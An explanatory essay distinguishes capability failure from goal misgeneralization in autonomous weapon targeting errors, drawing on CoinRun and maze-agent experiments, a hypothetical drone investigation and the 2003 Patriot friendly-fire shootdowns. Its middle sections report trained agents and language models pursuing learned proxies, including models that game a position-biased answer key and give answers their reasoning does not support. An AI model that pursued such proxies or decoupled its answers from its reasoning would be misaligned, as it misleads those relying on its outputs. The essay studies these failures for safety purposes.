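# Capability failure and goal misgeneralization in autonomous targeting errors

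## How a weapon picks a target, and the ways it can pick wrongly

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. Such weapons predate the current debate about them. On a broad reading, they include landmines. They also include Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the US Navy in 1980. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how Phalanx searches for airborne threats, tracks them and fires with no operator input during the engagement. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where.

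A weapon can strike the wrong thing for two broad reasons. It may have been unable to do its job in the conditions it met, or it may have done the job built into it well, but that job differed from the one its users had in mind. AI safety researchers call one version of this mismatch goal misgeneralization.

Two invented strikes show the difference between capability failure and goal misgeneralization. In both, an army sends a small attack drone over farmland to destroy a tank, but the drone destroys a tractor that runs on tracks. In the first strike, haze blurs the camera image, the software rates a dark patch as a probable tank, and the drone dives. In clear air, the same software would have told the tractor from a tank. In the second, the day is bright and the picture is sharp. The drone follows the tractor round a bend, corrects for the wind and hits the centre of the engine cover. Its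 software had learned from thousands of labelled pictures in which nearly everything on tracks was a tank, so training had made it very good at detecting tracked vehicles in general.

### From sensor to strike

*Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper that Richard Moyes wrote for Article 36, a British non-profit concerned with weapons, describes one process common to all autonomous weapons. Sensors produce data, a machine analyses the data, and force follows at a particular time and place if the analysis meets certain conditions. Errors are easier to trace if this process is divided into five steps: sense, detect, classify, select and steer.

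Sensing turns light, heat, sound, radar echoes or weight into data. Haze, darkness, mud on a lens or enemy jamming can corrupt that data, which affects every later step. Even a sensor that works perfectly limits the information available to the rest of the weapon. A pressure plate registers only pressure, so a mine built around one cannot represent a uniform or a rifle.

Detection separates a possible object from its background. The software can miss a tank under a net or report a warm rock as a possible target. Engineers set a threshold for detection, and lowering it makes the software miss fewer tanks but report more rocks.

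Classification labels the object, for example as a tank, truck or tractor. Software that detects and classifies objects is usually called automatic target recognition. Both hypothetical strikes went wrong at the classification step. Haze left one classifier with too little information. In the other strike, the tractor was clearly visible, but the classifier applied the wrong standard to it.

In the selection step, the weapon chooses which of the objects labelled as targets to attack, perhaps the nearest or the most valuable. This step also includes rules for holding fire. Article 36 considers rules of the form "attack x unless y is close by", where y might be a medical emblem. The weapon has to detect and classify y too, so such a rule can fail in all the same ways. For example, if the camera cannot resolve a dusty red cross, the rule will not prevent the attack. Moyes also objects that such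 a rule shifts the burden onto civilians to be recognisable, while the law presumes that things are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary.

After selecting a target, the weapon steers toward it. Steering can fail because a fin jams or because the tracking software switches from the target tank to a tractor that crosses in front of it. In the second case, the weapon hits something it never selected.

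Armed forces use a much longer version of this chain, and the weapon carries out only the last part. Under NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it, candidate targets pass through repeated political, operational and legal filters before anyone attacks. Targets that turn up suddenly go through a compressed sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Sari expects autonomous weapons to take over only late tasks for the foreseeable future, such as matching a candidate against a profile that people defined beforehand, because a drone has far less sensing and processing power than a headquarters. In the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Sari finds "select" used both broadly, to include the commander's choice of "enemy tanks", and narrowly, to mean only the machine's choice of a particular tank. The selection step in the chain above covers only the machine's choice.

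### Why there is always a proxy

None of these steps directly measures what the weapon's users care about. A commander wants to destroy enemy tanks, and whether a tank is an enemy's depends on who controls it, but sensors detect heat, shape and noise. A target's signature is how it appears to a given sensor, and one tank has several: a hot engine deck in infrared, a strong echo on radar, and a particular rumble through a microphone. The weapon needs a proxy, a measurable feature to use in place of "enemy tank".

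Writers on weapons law more often use the term "target profile" for the full set of conditions under which a weapon applies force. The proxy is the feature that the profile tests for. In the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the ICRC adviser Neil Davison gives the shape of a military vehicle and the movement of a person as examples. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) uses "proxy indicators" for the contours, features or gestures that a camera might capture when the targets are people. Weapons already in service use cruder features. Many landmines respond to weight, some anti-armour munitions to the shape of a heat source, certain torpedoes to sound and certain anti-missile systems to radar signature.

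Moyes argues that a weapon needs a proxy however advanced it is. It must have some way to turn sensor readings into a decision about whether to strike. Engineers may fix that method in advance or the system may build it for itself, but either way it can refer only to what the sensors measure. Better sensors and cleverer processing make the proxy richer but don't remove the need for one.

Some distinctions may be impossible to capture with any proxy. Workshop participants cited by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) said that some rules of war require judgements from context that cannot be translated into technical indicators. For example, a wounded soldier who can no longer fight is not a lawful target, but he may look much the same to a heat sensor as he did before he was wounded.

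Landmines show the widest gap between a weapon's intended target and what sets it off. Treaty law defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person. But its trigger may be a spring that gives way under more than 10 kilograms. Enemy soldiers weigh more than that, and so do farmers, cattle and trucks. An anti-vehicle mine can work the same way with a threshold of 150 kilograms, which far fewer things reach.

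Moyes draws two overlapping circles: *P*, everything that matches the weapon's target profile, and *T*, everything the users mean to attack. In the overlap, the weapon does what the users want. It will pass over targets in *T* that fall outside *P*, and it could wrongly hit anything in *P* that falls outside *T*. Shrinking *P* prevents some wrong hits but tends to exclude real targets too, so designers trade one error against the other.

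How often a weapon hits the wrong target also depends on what is nearby. Moyes imagines a weapon that seeks the heat of vehicle engines in general. It would do well against an armoured column in an empty desert. On a road shared with civilians, where five of the twenty running engines belong to armoured vehicles, it would have a one in four chance of hitting what the commander wanted, assuming it is equally likely to find any of the engines. The surroundings probably explain much of why navies have been content with systems like Phalanx. Sari notes that such systems have mostly faced missiles and military aircraft in places where civilians are largely absent, so little else matched the target profile. Sari also expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to a wider range of surroundings and targets.

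A move of that sort is a distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or designed for and those it meets in use. Conditions can also change over time in the same place. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives the example of an army that changes its uniforms, which makes its soldiers harder for an existing classifier to recognise. Distribution shift can cause either kind of failure. One drone lost its ability to read the scene because of haze that was missing from its training pictures. The other drone's abilities stayed intact when it encountered tractors, which its training pictures had also lacked, but the encounter revealed what it had learned to seek.

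### Capability failures, written proxies and learned proxies

A capability failure occurs when a weapon does not perceive, decide or steer well enough, in the conditions it meets, to do what its users intended. Examples are the drone in the haze, the jammed fin, and a classifier that needs two seconds when the approach allows one.

The drone in clear air made a proxy error. It worked as built but engaged something that matched its proxy and was not what its users meant to hit. "As built" includes whatever the software learned in training, which may surprise even its developers.

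Proxies have different origins, though, and the origin matters. Suppose the second drone had contained no machine learning, and engineers had given it a rule to attack anything with tracks and a hot engine. It would still have destroyed the tractor, but by following a written proxy, one that engineers deliberately put into the system as a rule, a threshold or a homing principle. The mine's spring is another written proxy. Whoever chose a written proxy can usually state it in a sentence, and may have known that it would also match tractors and accepted the risk.

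The drone in the original story had a learned proxy, which a system picks up from its training data without anyone choosing it. Its developers specified tanks as the target, and every picture labeled "tank" showed one, but nothing in the data required the software to distinguish tanks from other tracked vehicles.

Only the learned kind fits the idea of goal misgeneralization. The formal definitions come from research on trained agents. Roughly, they describe a system that keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Writers on weapons do not always distinguish this from ordinary misidentification. Colijn and Podar define the term in much the same way, then illustrate it with an invented surveillance drone that is meant to track enemy movements but starts to follow humanitarian convoys as "suspicious". This could be goal misgeneralization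 if training had rewarded the drone for following any column of trucks. It could just as well be a weak classifier that confuses one truck with another. Readers cannot tell which, because the scenario does not specify what the drone learned.

Learned proxies are also harder to find before they do harm. Anyone can read "10 kilograms" off a data sheet, but Article 36 warns that with machine learning, people may be unable to establish which features of an object trigger recognition, and that false triggers may not resemble the target in any way a human would notice. The tractor is an easier case because anyone can see what it has in common with a tank.

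Real weapons can mix these categories. A written instruction to attack tanks may rely on a trained classifier to identify them, so the written proxy depends on a learned one. Haze might also hide everything about a vehicle except its tracks, in which case poor perception and a bad proxy would both contribute to the error.

### When the users choose the wrong target

In every case so far, the machine hit something its users did not intend to hit. A weapon can also hit its intended target when its users chose that target by mistake. If an intelligence officer mistook the tractor's shed for a tank garage, and a missile then flew to the shed's coordinates, the missile would have worked correctly.

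Article 36 separates weapons that apply force to a "where and when", such as artillery shells and ordinary aircraft bombs, from those that apply force to a "what". With a shell, a person has already judged that the target is at a certain place, and if the intelligence is bad, the shell lands accurately on the wrong building. The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces did something similar in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, when they directed a strike at a primary school after failing to update their targeting databases. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the US State Department rejects this finding.

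Software can contribute to mistakes like these even when the weapon itself does not pick the target. Armed forces now use decision-support systems that sift intelligence and recommend targets, and such a system may well rely on a bad proxy of its own. Sari nevertheless distinguishes these systems from autonomous weapons, because at least one human decision comes between their output and any use of force.

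The border with proxy error is not sharp. A commander who sends the engine-heat weapon down a road full of civilian cars has also chosen badly, and Moyes thinks it "wholly unsatisfactory" for that commander to claim ignorance of what the profile covered. The strike still counts as a proxy error because nobody meant to hit the cars, but the commander's bad judgement explains why the weapon was on that road.

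Two questions remain about the real cases. The first is whether weapons in service hit the wrong thing mostly because they lack capability, because they follow a proxy that engineers wrote, or because they follow a proxy that training produced. The second is why the cause matters if the tractor is destroyed regardless.

The type of failure matters for repair and testing. A camera that works through haze might have saved the first tractor, but on the track-seeking drone it would only have put tractors at risk in more kinds of weather. Test flights in bad weather would expose the haze problem but could miss the other one for years unless there was a crawler tractor on the range. Responsibility also depends on whether a proxy was written or learned, because only a written proxy has an author who can explain the choice. The wreck is the same in each case, so to tell which failure occurred, investigators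 need the weapon's logs, its recorded sensor data, or its software and the pictures used to train it.

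## The CoinRun experiment and a test for telling the two failures apart

The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralization uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left edge of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Software generates the levels, so the supply of new ones is unlimited. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play the game by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to a numerical reward. The agents received only the pixels on the screen as input. Their only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the level.

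In training, the coin always sat at the far right of the level, next to a wall. After practice on 100,000 levels, the agent reached it reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places and let the agent play without further training. It still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, but in training, going right earned exactly as many points as going for the coin and was apparently easier to learn.

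An agent that runs right will bump into some coins by accident, so the number of missed coins means little without a baseline. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible to it. Their agent missed somewhat less often, so the coin may have influenced it slightly. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment at DeepMind and found almost no influence. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

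When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often, and raising that percentage helped further. In the DeepMind version, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

The agent could also fail by dying or getting stuck before it reached either the coin or the end of the level. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate this capability failure by altering the contrast of the images the agent receives. The level and controls stay the same, but the agent's skill does not carry over to the altered images.

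Shah and colleagues produced both failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully around every obstacle, lost points, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

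### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of the path that a system takes. One is that the system is an "agent", which pursues some goal. The other is that it is a "device", which follows a fixed rule from what it observes to what it does. Each explanation gets a probability by adding up all its versions, weighted by how plausible each version was beforehand:

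P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

P(path | device) = Σ P(path | rule) × P(rule)

A system misgeneralizes its goal if, in new conditions, it earns little of the intended reward and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with paths they had constructed. The agent explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for paths that led directly to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and, as the researchers acknowledge, soon becomes intractable in complex settings, so it seems unlikely that anyone could run it on a weapon's flight log.

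Shah and colleagues replace the calculation with a looser description and add a condition. In their definition, the system fails at the intended task in the new setting but behaves as if it were doing well at another task that also fitted its training. It must also still be *capable* of the intended task in that setting, meaning that people could tune it to do the task quickly compared with teaching it from scratch, for example with a small amount of extra training. The system doesn't need to contain anything that represents a goal.

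The capability condition matters a great deal for weapons. If the CoinRun screen had been so coarse that the coin vanished into the background, the agent would have run right just as neatly, and this would still have counted as goal misgeneralization under the agent-or-device comparison. Shah's condition makes it a capability failure, because no quick tuning can make an agent find a coin that its pixels don't show. If a tank and a tractor each cover the same six pixels at long range, a drone that dives onto the tractor has likewise had a capability failure, even if the dive looks purposeful.

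### Four questions about a targeting error

Researchers can rerun a game as often as they like, while an accident investigator may have a single wreck. Four questions carry the two definitions over to weapons:

1. Could this system perceive the intended target in those conditions?
2. Was its behaviour orderly, and does it repeat?
3. Does one proxy predict both its successes and its errors?
4. Did the system learn that proxy, or did engineers write it?

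The test begins with perception because a "no" is enough to classify the error as a capability failure. The evidence has to come from the weapon's own sensors, since a person nearby may have had a much better view. If the software is trained, Shah's condition also requires that, after brief retraining, it should be able to tell the intended target from the thing it hit. A landmine passes in a crude sense, because an enemy soldier on the plate would have set it off. Its failure to tell soldiers from farmers comes from its written proxy.

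Erratic errors also point to a capability failure. A classifier that changes its label from frame to frame probably has too little information. Consistent errors are weaker evidence of goal misgeneralization, because a capability failure can also produce them. A misaligned sight, for example, may put every shot two metres to the left.

The proxy also has to explain the successes, because an investigator can easily invent one to fit a single error, for example by claiming that a system that crashed had the goal of crashing. "Go right" explains both the coins that the CoinRun agent collected in training and the ones it later ran past. A misaligned sight explains the misses but doesn't explain why the weapon aimed at those objects.

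If a proxy passes the test, the strike was a proxy error. The specification, code and training data should then show whether engineers chose the proxy. If training produced it instead, the error may be goal misgeneralization.

### The crane truck

Suppose an army fields drones to attack truck-mounted rocket launchers. On a clear day, one of the drones dives onto a crane truck at a building site. Investigators recover the video and a copy of the software.

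In the video, the crane truck is as large and sharp as the launchers that other drones of this type have hit. The investigators briefly train the classifier further on 200 new pictures, compared with the 40,000 it originally learned from. On fresh pictures taken at the same range, it now labels 46 of 50 launchers correctly and mistakes only 3 of 50 crane trucks for launchers. The video therefore contained enough detail to tell the two apart, and the classifier needed only a small adjustment to use it.

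The investigators then replay the approach 100 times in a simulator, with slight changes in height and lighting. The drone picks the crane truck 96 times and aims at nearly the same point each time, so its behaviour is orderly.

One engineer notices that a crane at work and a launcher ready to fire both have a long arm raised at an angle. Before testing, the team writes down its prediction that the drone attacks trucks with raised arms and ignores other trucks. They remove the warhead and fly 200 passes over a test range in clear air, then another 200 in fog.

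| Truck on the range | Attacked in clear air | Attacked in fog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launcher, tubes raised | 48 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Launcher, tubes lowered | 4 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Crane truck, arm raised | 45 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| Crane truck, arm lowered | 2 of 50 | 14 of 50 |

In clear air, the description "it attacks launchers" fits 105 of the 200 passes, barely better than chance, while "it attacks raised arms" fits 187. The raised-arms proxy also predicted that the drone would ignore nearly every launcher with its tubes lowered, an error nobody had reported.

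The code contains no rule about arms, so the drone had learned its proxy from the training set. In that set, 5,970 of the 6,000 pictures of launchers showed the tubes raised, and no picture showed a crane at work. Because the proxy was learned, the error was goal misgeneralization by Shah's definition.

In fog, "launchers" fits the drone's behavior on 103 passes and "raised arms" fits it on 107. Neither explains much, and the drone attacks every kind of truck about a third of the time. If the strike had happened in fog, the correct diagnosis would have been capability failure, even though the software contained the same learned proxy.

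### Whether a classifier can have a goal

There is a serious objection to calling the crane truck error goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent had learned both how to dodge enemies and where to go, so researchers could see that it still dodged enemies while heading to the wrong place. A classifier only labels pictures, so when it labels a crane truck as a launcher, a sceptic can say that it is bad at labelling and has no other intact skill that could serve a wrong goal.

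Langosco and colleagues concede part of this, writing that the two failures are difficult to disentangle in supervised learning, where software learns from labelled examples. They use reinforcement learning because it lets them distinguish an agent's understanding of how its world behaves from the reward it seems to pursue.

Shah and colleagues apply the term "goal misgeneralization" to classifiers. They discuss one that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, and another that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. They describe the wrong goals as "detect rulers" and "detect snow", and the capability that survived as detecting features in images. This fits their definition, which concerns only behaviour.

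For a classifier on its own, the sceptic has the better argument. A classifier that mislabels an image has almost always still detected the image's features, so requiring a "surviving capability" excludes very few errors. But a drone also follows a moving vehicle, corrects for wind and steers to an aim point, and these abilities can keep working when the label is wrong. Engineers may have written the steering by hand, in which case training supplied only the wrong aim. The weapon as a whole still meets Shah's definition of goal misgeneralization, though it would not meet a stricter one that required a system to have learned both its skills and its aim.

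The crane-truck drone needs different training data under either definition, so the name matters little. "Learned proxy" is the safer description for a classifier considered alone, including radar recognition software that relies on the background instead of the vehicle.

### Several proxies can fit

The drone might be responding to the raised arm, to any diagonal line against the sky, or to the shadow that a raised arm casts. Langosco and colleagues faced the same difficulty with CoinRun, because an agent that runs to the end of a level could be heading right or heading for the wall. To find out which, they made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right.

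The researchers also examined the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin did not discernibly change them. So training had produced two different proxies in one system, and the agent's movements followed only one.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats the general problem formally. It proves that if two goals call for the same best behaviour in every training setting but diverge elsewhere, training may produce a capable agent with the wrong one, so more data from the same settings won't help. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, adds that behaviour alone cannot show which goal a system has learned, or whether it has learned one at all.

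An investigator can tolerate some of this uncertainty. A proxy is useful if it predicts what the weapon will hit, even if the weapon's internal workings are unknown, and tests can distinguish between proxies that predict different targets. If the drone ignores a raised crane arm in front of a hillside, for example, the diagonal line against the sky becomes the better explanation. Repairing the weapon depends more on identifying the right proxy. If the team adds pictures of crane trucks to the training set and the real proxy is the diagonal line, the next drone may dive onto a ladder.

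### When a wrong goal looks like incapacity

Hadshar also points out that a wrong goal can look like ordinary incompetence. Someone who tests the ruler-detecting classifier on varied photographs will find only that it is bad at recognising cancer. This may partly explain why the review found no examples of goal misgeneralization outside demonstrations. People are unlikely to deploy a system that performs badly, and if they do, they may record its errors as a lack of skill.

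Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a version of CoinRun for language models that addresses this problem. They trained models on multiple-choice maths questions whose right answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B scored 31% on the shuffled questions, against 82% without the biased training. It chose option A 94% of the time, which a merely confused model would not do. The score alone would have suggested that the model had lost its ability to do maths, since guessing would give 25%.

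The models' written reasoning provided further evidence. In 66% of answers from Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the model selected a wrong option even though its reasoning supported the correct solution, as judged by a second language model. A simpler check, which searched the reasoning for the correct number, gave 19%. The size of the effect depends on the measure, but both figures were lower with unbiased training, at 6% and 0%.

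Mishra and colleagues then gave the models 200 more steps of training on shuffled questions, which is close to the quick tuning that Shah's condition calls for. In Qwen2.5-3B, the mismatch between reasoning and answer almost disappeared. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B recovered only partly, and two of its runs still chose option A for about 84% of questions on other subjects, such as biology and logic. A drone produces no written reasoning, but investigators can still record which wrong targets it chooses most often and see how it responds to brief retraining. They would also need to test the retrained drone in conditions very different from those used for retraining.

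The test may sometimes give no clear answer. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. Making that estimate is a capability, and a poor estimate lets bad targets through, so better estimates reduce both kinds of failure.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that goals can misgeneralize but notes that many of the examples rely on very simple systems. He argues that such errors become rarer and narrower as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments. The maths experiment gives this argument mixed support. The larger Qwen models mostly resisted the shortcut, but Llama 3.1-8B did not, although it was bigger than some of the models that resisted. The argument applies least to software that has to fit on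 a small drone and may have learned from a narrow set of pictures.

### Predicting and preventing a learned proxy

If learned proxies follow regular patterns, engineers might be able to predict them from a system's training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had not specified how the agents should choose, but their choices were consistent enough for Brown and Young to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. These scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs that had not been used to calculate them.

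Shape usually mattered more than colour to these agents. An earlier maze agent trained by Langosco and colleagues preferred colour. After learning to find a yellow line, it went for a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So engineers can't assume that agents will always prefer one kind of feature. Brown and Young also found that goals from an early stage of training persisted after the agents had trained on something else. If this holds beyond toy mazes, a targeting system built on top of an older one could inherit its proxies. Brown and Young then built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone, but they tested it on only one type of network and one kind of task.

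Preventing goal misgeneralization can be harder than the 2% figure from CoinRun suggests. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was somewhere else in about 10% of the training levels. In another task, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, placing it away from the dish in 1% of the levels was enough to prevent the error.

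They also proved that rare exceptions may not help. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and training stops once the agent's average is within 0.02 of the best possible. If the cheese is away from the corner in only 1% of levels, a mouse that ignores the cheese in all of those levels averages at most 0.01 below the best possible score, so training can stop without correcting it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the method keeps selecting those levels until the mouse learns to find the cheese. They proved that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization across all the levels it can choose from. Correcting the goal matters more as systems improve, because greater skill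 at pursuing the wrong goal can make the outcome worse.

The practical versions did better than ordinary training in most experiments, and all of them succeeded in the corner task when the cheese was outside the corner in just 1% of levels. The most reliable version could calculate the best possible score for every maze exactly, which real projects usually can't do. When one of the methods had to estimate that score in a more complex task with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training.

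All of these methods need situations in which the proxy and the intended goal lead to different actions, along with a correct reward in those situations. The developers of the rocket-launcher drone would have needed a source of pictures that included correctly labelled cranes at work, before anyone suspected that raised arms were the problem.

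## Three friendly-fire incidents with Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

After a US Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet in March 2003, investigators could look up the proxy because engineers had programmed it into the weapon. In the crane truck example, investigators had to work out the proxy from test flights.

Patriot is a ground-based air defence system that the US Army first fielded in 1984. Each battery has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and launchers. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

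During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop short-range ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005), a report by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force (RAF) board of inquiry. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, ZG710 was the second of a pair of Tornados returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun his descent when a Patriot missile struck the aircraft at 17,938 feet, killing him and his navigator.

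The Tornado had appeared on the battery's radar display as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. Patriot's computer recognised such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic identification signal. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it started descending towards the runway. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

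In terms of Moyes's two circles, the engineers had enlarged *P*, the things that match the profile, to include missiles from around the world, while *T*, the missiles that Iraq could fire, was much smaller. Broad criteria appeal to a crew whose radar is the target, because a narrow rule might miss an unfamiliar missile. In Kuwait, however, the extra breadth added little protection and made the profile match a jet returning to land.

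The Tornado's identification signal should still have prevented the shootdown. In an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a radar unit sends a coded query and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working but received no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the cockpit might not have shown a warning. Ground crew had checked the equipment before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that it had replied to any query during the mission.

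Mode 1 was a second way to identify the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. Relying on the relay may have made the codes harder to obtain, and it left the crew with a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. The other Tornado's IFF was working, according to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication. A crew with the full picture might have recognised the track with no IFF response as the second aircraft in a pair.

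The crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little training on false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

If a few more seconds of the same radar data would have corrected the label, the radar could follow the Tornado well enough to tell it from a missile. The board reported no error in the measured height, speed or direction. The battery tracked a real object that met the programmed criteria, and the crew fired in line with their rules of engagement. This was a proxy error, in which the programmed criteria were the proxy for identifying a missile.

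The battery's failure to recognise the Tornado was only partly a failure of perception. The missing Mode 1 codes took away one means of recognition, but the Mode 4 query worked, and the Tornado did not reply. The computer then counted the lack of a reply as a sign of a hostile missile, although a friendly jet with a blown power supply would not reply either. That inference was part of the written proxy. The broken equipment made the Tornado match the proxy, and the battery crew's training made them unlikely to question the match.

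When people write a proxy themselves, they can also learn of its faults before anyone dies. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, quotes the weapons analyst Paul Scharre on the Patriot case. Operational testing had already revealed the risk that the system would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or covered it in operator training.

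The American and British accounts emphasize different causes. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF, as the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports. The British board listed eight contributory factors, and Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account fits the evidence better because, although a working IFF would have prevented the shot, tighter criteria or a short delay probably would have too.

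### The F/A-18

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had labelled the jet a ballistic missile. That error is harder to explain, because a jet in level flight moves very differently from a falling missile.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the official findings released by CENTCOM, which describe the sequence of events but do not explain it. One battery identified the jet as an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which recorded its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery. The reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The batteries' agreement was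 weaker evidence than it seemed, because two radars of the same type can share a fault.

Hawley gives a fuller account, which he presents as his own view and not the Army's. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put launchers on standby so that crews could take a second look before firing. When the missile track appeared, the officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

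Hawley also says the track was false, produced by electromagnetic interference rather than a missile. When the interceptor arrived, its own seeker searched for a missile and found the F/A-18.

Other evidence shows that false tracks were common. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, reported for a Texas television station from inside the battalion that later fired on White. Before the invasion, he saw nonexistent missiles appear on its screens. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at the crew not to shoot, and soldiers said they had nearly brought down a Navy F/A-18. An internal Army report found that a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the war, but that nobody had warned the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines. According to Riggs's unnamed Army sources, one battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once on the day after White's death,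 and its officers held fire because they no longer trusted the system.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who took no part in the official inquiries, proposed a mechanism. He labelled it a guess in the title of his slides, *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. A radar measures distance by timing its own echo. If two similar radars follow the same aircraft, the first may also pick up the second one's pulse after it bounces off the aircraft. The first radar treats the late pulse as its own echo from something farther away. The false target appears too distant by

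(speed of light × delay + any extra distance the pulse travelled) ÷ 2

Postol's example uses a delay of 0.1 milliseconds, in which light travels 30 kilometres. Because a radar signal travels out and back, the false target appears half that distance, 15 kilometres, beyond the aircraft. It also appears higher, because it lies on the same upward line of sight. An aircraft 20 kilometres away at a height of 9 kilometres would produce a false target at a height of nearly 16 kilometres. Postol calculated that for some aircraft heights and radar positions, the false target's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

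If Hawley and Postol are right, this was a capability failure at the sensing step. The radar showed an object that was not there, so even sensible classification criteria could have led to a launch. If CENTCOM's wording is literally correct, the radars tracked the jet itself, and the mistake was in classification.

One detail from Riggs complicates the ghost explanation. His sources said that another display of flight data would have shown whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the battery fired before anyone could check. Another battery, about 100 miles to the south, received orders to fire on White's wingman, whose jet also appeared as a missile. Its officers had more time, examined the data and held fire. That check would have been less useful against a ghost that moved just like a missile.

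Nobody is likely to resolve this now, since none of the battalion's data recorders was working, according to Riggs. Capability failure is still the more likely diagnosis, because the crews had been seeing nonexistent missiles for weeks. Patriots had also fired at phantom targets in the 1991 Gulf War. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* records that an Army official later blamed electronic noise from American equipment.

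### Two aircraft in 41,000 sorties

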